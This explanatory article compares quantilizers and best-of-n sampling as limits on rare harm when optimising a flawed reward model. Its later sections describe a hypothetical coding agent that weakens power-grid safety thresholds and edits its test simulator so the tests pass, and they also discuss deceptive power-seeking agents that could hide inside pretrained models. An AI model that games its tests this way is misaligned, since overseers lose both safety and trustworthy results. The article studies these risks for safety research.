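Taylor's paper is about systems that maximise an objective that omits something people care about. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system told to win money on the stock market, with an objective that ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks them by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

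For a language model, the actions are responses and the base distribution is the base policy. Responses in the top fraction keep their relative frequencies, so the quantilizer returns y with probability

$$Q_q(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)/q & \text{if } y \text{ is in the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A response that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability. In the earlier example, where A, B and C have base probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 and C scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 returns C 20% of the time, B 80% of the time and never A. At q = 1, the quantilizer is the base policy. As q approaches zero, it always returns the highest-scoring response that the base policy can produce.

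#### The limit on expected cost

Let c(y) be any harm that the proxy reward leaves out, measured so that it is never negative. No density ratio exceeds 1/q, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c]=\sum_y Q_q(y\mid x)\,c(y)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,c(y)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}[c].$$

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base policy, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. This bound holds even if the operator doesn't know c.

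Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the theorem in terms of true performance, which is the proxy reward plus a hidden reward that is never positive here. If the hidden reward lowers the base policy's performance by at most k on average, it lowers the quantilizer's by at most k/q, so the quantilizer's average true performance is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q.

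This gives a way to choose q. Suppose proxy rewards are standard normal under the base policy and k is 0.02. The top tenth has an average proxy reward of 1.75 and a possible loss of 0.2, so its guarantee is 1.55. The top hundredth has an average of 2.67 but a possible loss of 2, so its guarantee is only 0.67. The guarantee is highest, at about 1.66, near q = 0.05.

#### In what sense it is optimal

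Taylor also proved that no other policy with this cost limit has a higher average proxy reward. The limit requires a policy's expected cost to be at most 1/q times the base policy's for every non-negative cost function. One such function assigns 1 to a single response and 0 to all others, so the limit caps each response's probability at 1/q times its base probability. The quantilizer gets the most proxy reward under these caps because it raises the top-scoring response's probability to its cap, then the next one's, and so on until the probabilities sum to one.

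The result assumes the operator knows nothing about the cost except that it is never negative. An operator who knows that only a certain kind of response can do harm could restrict that kind and select more strictly among the rest.

#### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car between two hills, controlling a hopping robot and playing video pinball. The base distribution was human play. On all three tasks, a reinforcement learning agent got a high proxy reward but low true performance, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the human players on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

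The cost theorem applied only to pinball, where the hidden reward was a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers were networks trained on the top-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated quantilizers as defined. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about the theorem.

### The same cost limit for best-of-n

Best-of-n can return a response only if at least one of the n draws produced it. The chance of that is at most n times the response's base probability, so

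$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)\;\le\;n\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x).$$

The exact formula of Beirami and colleagues leads to the same limit. If a response covers the percentiles from a to b, best-of-n returns it with probability

$$b^n-a^n=(b-a)\big(b^{n-1}+b^{n-2}a+\dots+a^{n-1}\big),$$

and each of the n terms in the second bracket is at most 1. The limit also covers whole categories of output, such as all responses that reveal a password.

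The cost theorem then follows with n in place of 1/q. There is also a direct proof. Costs are never negative, so the returned response's cost is at most the total cost of all n candidates, which averages n times the base policy's expected cost. Best-of-n therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

Neither argument depends on how the system chooses among the n draws. The limit therefore holds for soft best-of-n and any other rule that returns one of its n samples, even if an adversary designed the reward model to give harmful responses the highest scores.

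Mroueh provides a family of bounds that connects this limit to the one on KL. The Rényi divergence of order α is a measure that gives more weight to large density ratios as α rises. It becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. For best-of-n it is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\frac{n^{\alpha}}{\alpha(n-1)+1},$$

which tends to log n as α grows. The table gives the values for n = 10, in nats.

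| Order α | Best-of-10, at most | Quantilizer with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL divergence) | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.30 |
| Infinity (log of the largest ratio) | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The quantilizer's divergence from the base policy is the same at every order because its density ratio is 10 for every response it can return. Most responses that best-of-10 returns have a ratio below 10, so its average ratio is lower than its maximum.

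### How the two policies differ at n = 10

With no tied scores, best-of-10 has a density ratio of 10u⁹ at percentile u, which reaches 10 only at the top. The ratio is 3.9 at the 90th percentile and less than 1 below about the 77th. All ten draws miss the top tenth with probability 0.9¹⁰, so about 35% of the time best-of-10 returns a response the quantilizer would have excluded.

As a result, best-of-10 scores lower on average than the quantilizer with the same maximum ratio. Its responses have a mean percentile of 0.909, compared with 0.95 for the quantilizer. If scores are standard normal, the average score is 1.54 for best-of-10 and 1.75 for the quantilizer.

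The harm each policy does depends on where the harmful responses rank. The table shows how many times more often each policy returns them than the base policy does.

| Location of the harmful responses | Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by proxy score | 10 | 9.6 |
| Spread evenly over the top 10% | 10 | 6.5 |
| Between the 80th and 90th percentiles | 0 | 2.4 |
| Spread evenly over all responses | 1 | 1 |

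Best-of-10 and a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of responses are almost equally likely to produce harmful text if the reward model gives that text its very highest scores. If the harmful responses score just below the top tenth, the quantilizer never produces them, while best-of-10 produces them more than twice as often as the base policy does.

Best-of-n can look better or worse than a quantilizer, depending on which quantity is held fixed. A quantilizer has a KL divergence of log(1/q) from the base policy and a win rate of 1 − q/2 against it.

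| Policy | Largest density ratio | KL in nats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| Quantilizer, same largest ratio (q = 0.1) | 10 | 2.30 | 95.0% |
| Quantilizer, same win rate (q = 0.182) | 5.5 | 1.70 | 90.9% |
| Quantilizer, same KL (q = 0.246) | 4.1 | 1.40 | 87.7% |

At equal KL, best-of-10 wins more often than the quantilizer. This is expected, because Gui and colleagues found that best-of-n has close to the highest possible win rate for its KL. At an equal maximum ratio, the quantilizer wins more often, which follows from Taylor's optimality result when the percentile is the proxy reward. In general, a quantilizer can match the win rate of best-of-n with a maximum ratio of (n+1)/2, about half that of best-of-n.

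An operator who mainly wants to preserve the base policy's general behaviour has reason to compare policies at equal KL. Comparing them at equal maximum ratio is better for an operator worried about rare disasters, and on that basis best-of-n wastes almost half of the ratio it is allowed.

### Resampling until a score passes a threshold

A short loop is enough to build a quantilizer for a language model with a reward model, although LessWrong's tag page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

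1. Choose a score threshold.
2. Draw a response from the base policy and score it.
3. Return the response if its score exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The output is a random base-policy response that passes, so this is an exact quantilizer with q equal to the base policy's chance of passing.

The loop is a special case of rejection sampling, which Sriraman and Block credit to John von Neumann. Rejection sampling draws responses from the base policy and accepts each response y with probability w(y)/M, where w(y) is the target policy's density ratio to the base policy and M is an upper bound on w. The first accepted response follows the target policy exactly. For a quantilizer, w is 1/q above the threshold and 0 below it. With M = 1/q, rejection sampling accepts every response above the threshold and rejects every response below it, as the loop does.

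The acceptance probability can't exceed 1, so the method treats any ratio above M as if it were M. Applying the method to the tilted policy would therefore limit that policy's most extreme amplification. Reinforcement learning aims for the same tilted policy without this cap.

#### Cost in samples

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 needs 10 draws on average, the same number as best-of-10, and its responses get higher proxy scores. But the number of draws varies, and about 1% of queries need more than 44. Best-of-10 always takes exactly 10 draws, which can run in parallel.

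A compromise is to draw up to ten responses, returning the first that passes or the best of the ten if none does. This takes 6.5 draws on average and has a win rate of 90.4%, almost as high as best-of-10. Its largest density ratio is also only 6.5, because the chance of drawing a given response, and so of returning it, is at most its base probability times the expected number of draws.

#### Setting the threshold

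The bigger problem is choosing the threshold, because scores differ between prompts. A threshold that a tenth of responses pass on one prompt might admit only one in 10,000 on another. The loop then needs 10,000 draws on average and can make a response 10,000 times more likely than it is under the base policy. Capping the number of draws restores the guarantee, since a response's probability can't grow by a factor larger than the cap.

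Alternatively, the operator can set the cutoff separately for each prompt by using the rule that Sriraman and Block propose for large n, for instance by drawing 100 responses and returning one of the top 10 at random. The largest density ratio is then at most 10, because each of the 100 draws has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned. The mean percentile is 0.946, close to the exact quantilizer's 0.95, but every query requires 100 samples.

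### Why a limit on the ratio is stronger than a limit on KL

If no density ratio exceeds n, the average log ratio can't exceed log n. A limit on the ratio therefore implies a limit on KL, but not vice versa.

Suppose a harmful response has a base probability p, and a policy raises this to x while scaling down all other responses by a common factor. This is the cheapest way in KL to reach x, and it costs

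$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=x\log\frac{x}{p}+(1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-p}.$$

Setting this equal to the KL formula for best-of-n gives the highest probability that any policy with that divergence could assign to the harmful response. For a response with a base probability of one in a million, the two limits compare as follows.

| n | KL in nats | Best-of-n returns it at most | Some policy with the same KL returns it |
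|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.001% of the time | 13% of the time |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.0064% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.1% | 48% |

The difference is so large because KL depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. Raising the response's probability from one in a million to 48% multiplies it by almost half a million, but the natural log of that factor is only about 13.

A KL limit of 5.91 nats guarantees that a response makes up less than 1% of the output only if its base probability is below about 10⁻²⁵⁹. With best-of-1,000, a base probability below one in 100,000 is enough. Individual long responses do have probabilities around 10⁻²⁵⁹, but a harmful category usually includes a great many responses, and the relevant probability is that of the whole category.

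Best-of-n therefore protects against rare harm better than its KL divergence suggests. Knowing that a policy is best-of-1,000 gives an operator much stronger grounds for confidence than knowing only that a trained policy is 5.91 nats from the base policy.

### One false score among a million sentences

In December 2022, commenters on Buck Shlegeris's AI Alignment Forum post about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), discussed whether the same difference makes training riskier than sampling.

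The commenter davidad argued that filtering a model's outputs is safer than training on human feedback. People judge answers partly by proxies, such as how well reasoned an answer looks, and in ordinary text those proxies correlate with real quality. In davidad's view, training breaks that correlation by optimising the proxy, whereas filtering selects among texts in which the correlation still holds. Buck replied that training with a KL penalty should end at the tilted policy, which doesn't generally seem worse than best-of-n in this respect, and asked for a second opinion.

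LawrenceC, another commenter, agreed as long as the proxy reward has no huge upward errors, and described a case with one such error. In this case, a million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence has a false reward of 100,000. Only about one in 10,000 of the sentences with a reward above 99 is adversarial. LawrenceC wrote that with a KL penalty, it would be very tricky and perhaps impossible to improve the reward without outputting the adversarial sentence over and over.

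If all the sentences are equally likely under the base policy, one can calculate what each method does.

| Policy | KL in nats | Adversarial sentence | Average reward of the ordinary sentences returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 0.0001% | 50 |
| Only rewards above 99 | 4.61 | 0.01% | 99.5 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.61 | 0.01% | 99.0 |
| Tilted policy, β = 21,700 | 0.0004 | 0.01% | 50.04 |
| Tilted policy, β = 7,690 | 3.61 | 31% | 50.1 |
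| Tilted policy, β = 5,000 | 13.8 | 99.8% | 50.2 |

Thresholding and best-of-100 select almost the best ordinary sentences and return the adversarial one about once in 10,000 outputs. No value of β lets the tilted policy do both. A penalty strong enough to keep the adversarial sentence that rare leaves the probabilities of the ordinary sentences practically unchanged. At the KL divergence of best-of-100, the tilted policy returns the adversarial sentence 31% of the time. This is a small, finite version of the problem that Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tail theorem describes.

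LawrenceC's condition about huge errors matters because clipping the rewards removes the problem. If the developer caps every reward at 100, the tilted policy with β = 1 returns the adversarial sentence 0.01% of the time, and its ordinary sentences have an average reward of 99. Its KL divergence is 3.61 nats, so it is practically the same policy as best-of-100. The example therefore counts against unbounded rewards more than against the KL penalty.

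### The case that KL-penalised training is no worse

Buck later made the claim more precise: which method is worse at a given reward level depends on how the overseer's score and true quality vary together. Since best-of-n and the tilted policy reweight responses by score alone, each keeps the base policy's mix of good and bad among responses with the same proxy score. If g(r) is the average gold reward of base-policy responses with proxy reward r, then for either policy

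$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{gold reward}]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[g(r)\big].$$

When g is a straight line, as it is if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, best-of-n and a quantilizer with the same average proxy reward also have the same average gold reward, so neither is safer on average.

When g curves, the spread of the scores matters too. For example, suppose scores are standard normal and g(t) = t − t²/4, as in the earlier example about answer length. Best-of-64 then has an average score of 2.34 and improves quality by 1.17. A tilted policy with the same average score improves quality by only 0.97, because its scores vary more and g curves downwards. If g curved upwards instead, the tilted policy would do better.

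#### When training misses the tilted policy

This defence assumes that training reaches the tilted policy. Sam Marks, in an example worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, described a model that can't reach it. One part of the model produces text that is true and persuasive, one produces text that is only true, and one produces text that is only persuasive. Training can change only the parts' weights, which must sum to one.

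For instance, if the parts have equal weight and average outputs of 1, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, the model starts with a persuasiveness of 1 and a truthfulness of 0.67. Training for persuasiveness puts all the weight on the third part, which raises persuasiveness to 2 and lowers truthfulness to 0. Best-of-36 reaches about the same persuasiveness with a truthfulness of 1.17, because persuasive samples often get their score from the first part.

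Paul Christiano replied that the mismatch comes from a limit on what the model can represent, and that with a KL penalty only such a limit could produce it. Marks also doubted that the example explains the overoptimization seen in practice, because it doesn't explain why best-of-n overoptimizes too. Still, the measurements by Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed that real training runs fall short of the tilted policy, so a defence of the tilted policy doesn't automatically apply to a trained one.

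Another commenter, Erik Jenner, suspected that filtering seems safer partly because people rarely filter hard enough to match a trained model. LawrenceC similarly argued that matching a policy 30 nats from the base would take about e³⁰, or 10¹³, samples, and saw no clear reason to call best-of-10¹³ safe. The ratio limit supports this, since a cap of 10¹³ gives no protection against a response with a base probability of one in a million.

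#### Two kinds of worst case

LawrenceC also pointed out that KL-penalised training has an optimality result of its own. Like the quantilizer, it gives the best guaranteed outcome against a set of possible errors in the reward, but the set is different. For any non-negative cost c and any β > 0, a policy with a KL divergence of K satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]\;\le\;\beta\Big(K+\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}\big[e^{c/\beta}\big]\Big).$$

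The quantilizer's limit depends on the base policy's average cost, while the KL limit depends on the average of an exponential of the cost. The two limits differ most when harm is rare and severe. Suppose a one-in-a-million response has a cost of 1,000 and every other response has a cost of zero, so the base policy's expected cost is 0.001. The quantilizer's limit also applies to best-of-1,000 and guarantees an expected cost of at most 1. For an arbitrary policy with the same KL divergence, the KL limit guarantees at most about 478, even with the best choice of β.

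## When the limit on rare harm holds and when it lapses

Best-of-n never makes an output more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy. This suggests a short safety argument:

1. Harmful outputs have a small total probability p under the base policy.
2. The number of samples n is much smaller than 1/p.
3. The system applies best-of-n only once, to complete outputs.
4. Harmful outputs therefore have a probability of at most np, which is still small.

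For example, if the base policy produces a harmful output with probability p of one in a million and n is 100, the selected output is harmful with probability at most one in 10,000. The argument is valid, so any weakness must be in its premises.

### What the operator doesn't need to know

None of the premises is about the reward model, so the operator needn't know which responses the model overrates, how heavy the tails of its errors are, or whether someone has tampered with it. Most other protections require some knowledge of this kind. Ensembles help only where their members make different mistakes, and tuning n requires gold labels.

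A commenter on the introductory post *Explained simply quantilizers* cites Taylor's optimality theorem as the main reason to use something like a quantilizer when it is easy to specify a safe policy but hard to describe harm. The commenter calls best-of-n a simpler version that is almost as good.

The limit also covers indirect harm. MIRI discusses the objection that a system designed to accept good-enough results might build an unrestrained optimizer as an effective way to get them. A quantilizer will rarely do this if its base distribution rarely does, and the same is true of best-of-n. If the base policy launches such an optimizer once in a billion outputs, best-of-100 does so at most once in ten million. Any harm the optimizer then causes counts as harm from the output that launched it.

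The limit on expected harm assumes that the effects the reward model does not measure are never good. Suppose half of the base policy's medical answers include a useful warning, worth +1, and the other half omit it, worth −1, so the unmeasured effects average zero. If the reward model scores answers without the warning higher, best-of-10 sampling omits it 99.9% of the time, and the average falls to almost −1.

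Carey extends Taylor's theorem to this situation. If the ignored effects are worth at most c, a quantilizer can lose up to (1/q − 1)c on top of the usual k/q, where k is the largest average loss these effects can cause under the base policy. The same calculation for best-of-n gives (n − 1)c + nk, or 9 in the medical example. If the ignored benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base policy keeps any guarantee on the loss. The limit on the *probability* of a harmful output holds in all these cases.

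### How rare harm has to be

If 1% of the base policy's outputs are harmful, the bound np reaches 1 at n = 100 and no longer limits the probability of a harmful response. The exact worst-case probability is lower, at 1 − (1−p)ⁿ. It occurs when the reward model ranks every harmful response above every harmless one, so that best-of-n returns a harmful response whenever it draws one.

| Harmful share under the base policy | Worst case, n = 10 | Worst case, n = 100 | Worst case, n = 1,000 |
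|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A decent reward model should keep the rate of harm well below this limit, because it would rank most harmful responses low. But an operator who counts on that is trusting the reward model again, and the main appeal of the argument is that it doesn't require that trust.

Showing that harm is rare takes a lot of testing. If N independent samples contain no harmful output, the operator can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/N. Keeping harm under one in 10,000 at n = 100 requires p to be at most one in a million, which takes about three million clean samples to show. Someone or something also has to recognise harm in those samples, preferably without using the reward model that selects the outputs.

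The samples must come from prompts like those in actual use. The limit holds for each prompt and for any mix of prompts, but p can vary enormously from prompt to prompt. A jailbreak might raise the base policy's harmful share from one in a million to 10%, and the harmful share under best-of-10 could then be as high as 65%.

### Where a trusted base policy comes from

*Explained simply quantilizers* proposes approximating Taylor's distribution of likely human actions by asking many people to solve the task and training a model to imitate them. For language models, one of its commenters suggests using the model before any reinforcement learning, when it has only learned to predict text.

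Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examine that option in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of the data its developers collected, and a prompt as evidence about which text is likely to come next. On this view, the model's safety depends on whose text it is predicting. If it predicts a careful human expert, its outputs may well be safe, but it could also predict the output of another AI system, perhaps without the user realising. For example, a prompt that describes work beyond any human's ability might be evidence that an AI wrote what follows.

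Hubinger and colleagues consider careful use of predictive models the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. But they acknowledge that nobody knows what a capable pretrained model is doing internally, and the possibilities they list range from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent that seeks power. Human-written training data therefore makes a base policy more trustworthy but doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

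*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes how a search over a space rich enough to contain agents, such as programs or detailed plans, can find a candidate that has its own goal and therefore an incentive to look aligned. If the base policy seldom produces such candidates, they stay rare under best-of-n, which makes them at most n times as likely, however highly the reward model scores them. But if the base policy is itself such an agent, nothing guarantees that its harmful outputs are rare in the situations that matter.

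Another commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* worried that a superintelligent system could fill its list of options with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. Independent draws from a fixed distribution prevent this, because splitting a one-in-a-million action into a thousand variations leaves their combined probability at one in a million. The concern still applies if the system itself supplies the distribution.

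### When the base policy has had reinforcement learning

Most chat models have already had reinforcement learning before anyone applies best-of-n, so the limit applies relative to the trained model. If training raised a harmful behaviour from one in a million outputs to 1%, best-of-10 can raise it to 9.6%.

When the same reward model is used for training and selection, training makes the responses it overrates more common, and selection then makes them more common still. In LawrenceC's example of a million ordinary sentences and one adversarial sentence, the tilted policy at 3.61 nats returned the adversarial sentence 31% of the time. Best-of-4 on top of that policy would return it 77% of the time. Best-of-4 can still raise the probability by at most a factor of 4, but four times 31% is more than 100%, so the limit no longer gives any protection.

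Reinforcement learning can also make harm rarer, and developers use it for that purpose. An RL-trained base policy is acceptable if its own harmful share is low enough, but the operator has to measure that share directly and can't infer it from the fact that humans wrote the pretraining text. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether models trained on human feedback still behave like predictors. A trained policy might also behave well in every test and badly in a situation the testers didn't create, in which case even three million clean samples would be weak evidence.

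### One selection or many

Suppose an agent carries out a task in 20 steps. If it generates ten complete runs and keeps the highest-scoring one, no run becomes more than 10 times as likely as under the base policy. If it instead applies best-of-10 at each step, each step can contribute a factor of 10, so a full run can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely.

This matters most when harm requires a particular combination of steps. The table assumes that a harmful run needs 20 specific steps in a row, that the base policy takes each with the same probability, and that the reward model always scores them above the alternatives.

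| Base probability of each step | Whole run, base policy | Best-of-10 on complete runs, at most | Best-of-10 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 98% |
| 10% | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.02% |
| 1% | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻³⁹ | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |

In the first row, the base policy takes each step half the time, so a monitor that looks for unusual steps would find none. The full sequence is still a one-in-a-million event under the base policy, but selection at every step makes it the normal outcome.

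Best-of-n raises the risk of harm far less when a single step is enough to cause it and earlier steps don't affect its chances. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the wrong file at each of 20 steps deletes it in about 20 of every million runs. Best-of-10 at each step raises this to at most 200, a factor of 10.

Blockwise best-of-n has the same weakness, which is not apparent from its KL bound. In the earlier example, ten blocks with n = 4 had the same KL bound as one choice among roughly 1,600 complete responses. But the ten successive choices can make a response up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely, compared with at most roughly 1,600 times for the single choice.

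Selecting among complete runs avoids the multiplication but requires the agent to finish ten runs before choosing one. This is easy when a run only produces text. If the runs send emails or trade shares, the discarded ones have consequences too, and the expected harm is exactly ten times the base policy's, whichever run the reward model scores highest. To avoid this, the operator would need a simulation good enough to show how each run would end.

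### Quantilizers for sequences of decisions

According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions already tend to have very high or very low expected utility. When they do, average harm under the base distribution may be large, and a limit of ten times that average offers little protection.

Taylor also considered a series of independent games whose costs add up. Quantilizing each game separately still multiplies the total expected cost by at most 1/q, for the same reason as in the file-deletion example. Carey instead treats a whole policy as a single action and adds up its reward over a complete episode, so the factor of 1/q applies once. But the trained networks in Carey's experiments chose actions one at a time, and nothing guaranteed that their complete episodes stayed within the limit.

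Posts on the AI Alignment Forum developed a more general solution for problems with a finite number of states, where the agent's actions affect which state comes next. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim Z_\pi}[R(s)]\;-\;\eta\,\max_{s}\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)} .$$

Here R is the proxy reward for being in a state, σ is the base policy, and Z_π(s) is the share of its time that π spends in state s, usually with later times counting for less. η is the largest average hidden penalty that σ might be incurring. The subtracted term is the largest average penalty that π could incur, since an adversary would place the whole penalty on the state whose share has grown by the largest factor relative to σ.

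This puts the limit on the states the agent reaches instead of on each of its choices. Suppose the base policy spends a millionth of its time in a state where a customer database is gone. If the new policy can spend at most 10 times as long in any state as the base policy does, it spends at most a hundred-thousandth of its time in that one, even if reaching it takes 20 separate decisions.

The post shows how to find such a policy exactly by solving a linear program in polynomial time. This requires a list of all states and the probabilities of moving between them, which is realistic for a small planning problem but not for an agent that browses the web. Sampling from a top fraction doesn't work as a shortcut in general, because it may require a mix of states that no policy can produce. If harm depends on a combination of past events, the state has to record those events, so the number of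 states grows quickly.

A commenter on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Sampling a single response from a quantilizer is easy, but the difficult part is training a policy that acts over many steps and still respects a limit on the whole sequence.

### Rounds of retraining

Repeated rounds of best-of-n and retraining multiply the limit in the same way. If each round trains a model to imitate best-of-4 perfectly and uses it as the next base policy, the limit after ten rounds is a factor of 4^10, or about a million. The limit is the same even if the developer replaces the reward model after every round.

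Best-of-n sampling can only return one of the candidates drawn from the base policy. That limit no longer holds when a network is fine-tuned on the winning responses and imitates them imperfectly. The network generalises from those responses, so it may produce text that was never among the candidates. For example, a model trained on persuasive answers that contain small exaggerations might start to exaggerate more.

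The developer can respond by treating the new model as a new base policy after each round and measuring its harmful share again. The limit for the next selection can then be calculated from that measured share. For a target of one in a million, this takes three million samples per round with no harmful outputs, and the same difficulties with prompts and recognising harm remain. Keeping the original model for sampling and improving only the reward model avoids the issue, but the operator must then generate n samples for every query.

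### A billion uses

Across many separate uses, risks add instead of multiplying. If the base policy fails catastrophically once in a billion outputs, then a billion independent uses produce one expected failure under the base policy and up to 100 under best-of-100. The chance of at least one failure can rise from 63% to near certainty. Keeping the expected number below 0.01 over those billion uses at n = 100 would require a base probability below one in ten trillion, which ordinary testing could not confirm.

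Best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of a harmful output by at most n, so it can enlarge the base policy's existing risks but does not create new kinds of risk. If the base policy would probably fail on its own, it is arguably already unacceptable. This argument makes safety depend entirely on whether the base policy's rate of harmful outputs is low enough for the application. A rate that is acceptable for occasional insults from a chatbot may be far too high for irreversible errors.

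Harm can also exceed the limit when it depends on several uses together. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* warns that correlations between episodes, such as separate days of trading on the stock market, can multiply into something worse. Suppose a market crashes only if five trading agents all sell the same share on the same day, and each would do so independently 1% of the time. The base policy's chance of a crash is one in ten billion. If a faulty reward model scores selling above every other action, best-of-10 raises each agent's chance of selling to 9.6%, which is within the factor of 10, but it raises the chance of a crash to 8 in a million, about 80,000 times the base policy's.

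### Catastrophe through competence

The arguments so far assume that the base policy occasionally does harm and that selection makes this more common. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a different danger, in which random behaviour is harmless and only a capable optimizer can cause a catastrophe. Their example is a coding agent that maintains power-grid software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. An agent taking random actions would be unlikely to get a code change accepted.

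In their model, the designer gives each possible outcome a true reward between −1 and 1. The agent receives a proxy reward that the designer fixed in advance, without knowing the details of the environment. The agent then learns the environment and chooses the policy with the highest average proxy reward. The model compares its performance with two baselines:

- the *contemporary value* is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without any information, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies still;
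- the *primordial value* is the best average true reward from an agent that knows the environment but optimizes an objective chosen without any information.

Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be far lower, because a powerful agent with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two values.

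Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big).$$

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, in bits. Bern(v) is a coin that lands heads with probability v, where v is the primordial value, an average of the true reward, plus half the true reward's standard deviation. The attainability p_att is the chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome.

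A simplified case explains the formula. All outcomes are divided at random into L groups, and the environment makes just one group attainable. The agent picks the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. Since the designer doesn't know which group will be attainable, the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in most groups. Identifying each of these safe outcomes takes some information, so the total information needed grows in proportion to L, which is 1/p_att.

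For example, with V† = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p_att at one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. A pairwise comparison supplies at most one bit if the developer picks the pairs without knowing the true reward, so the developer would need at least 4 billion comparisons. The largest dataset in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* had 300,000.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger totals, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. But the information needed to identify a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long its description is. A terabyte per outcome would require safe outcomes to be almost unimaginably rare.

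The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible tells us nothing about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version in which outcomes in the same cluster have equal rewards. The bound then depends on how attainable a whole cluster is. They argue that a cluster's attainability is about as low as a single outcome's, provided that the outcomes in it are attainable in the same environments. If one broad cluster contained every future in which the grid keeps working safely, a capable agent could nearly always reach some part of it, and the multiplier would almost vanish. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends largely on how far reward models generalise about harm.

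#### Whether a cap on optimization avoids the result

The same paper proves that limited optimization can help even with a poor proxy, a result called "Goldilocks' Law". The limited optimizer maximises λ times the average proxy reward minus the KL divergence from a base distribution over the best uninformed policies. For any positive number of bits, there is a proxy containing at most that much information, and a λ, for which performance exceeds the contemporary value, provided only that those uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they actually do.

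The theorem is weaker than a safety guarantee. It shows that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but it doesn't cover every proxy a developer might have or give a method for finding λ. It also applies to a KL penalty rather than to best-of-n.

Best-of-n sampling makes any outcome at most n times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Suppose policies drawn from that distribution lead to an outcome below the safety threshold one time in a million. Choosing the best of 1,000 such policies by proxy reward then does so at most 0.1% of the time, however poorly the proxy tracks the true reward and however well the agent understands the environment. This doesn't contradict the main theorem, which assumes that the agent can pick any policy.

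Best-of-n also behaves differently when its objective is arbitrary. If a reward model gives each response a fixed random score, and all n draws are different, each draw is equally likely to win. Averaged over such reward models, the output is an ordinary base-policy response. Its value would drop to a primordial value only if n were so large that the sampler had drawn nearly everything the base policy can produce. The winner would then be a random string from that set, and most of those strings are gibberish.

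*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a model similar to that of Marklund and colleagues but predicts a plateau instead of a catastrophe. One reason is that it assumes responses about which the comparisons provide no information are, on average, as good as base-policy responses, whereas Marklund and colleagues assume they are worse. For best-of-n at practical n, the milder assumption seems closer to the truth.

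The cap also limits capability. Marklund and colleagues note that an agent kept close to its base policy can't deliver much of what makes advanced AI attractive, such as a cure that no human knows how to find. As another approach, they suggest continually updating the proxy reward, with the agent asking the designer about outcomes it is unsure of.

### Options that most objectives favour

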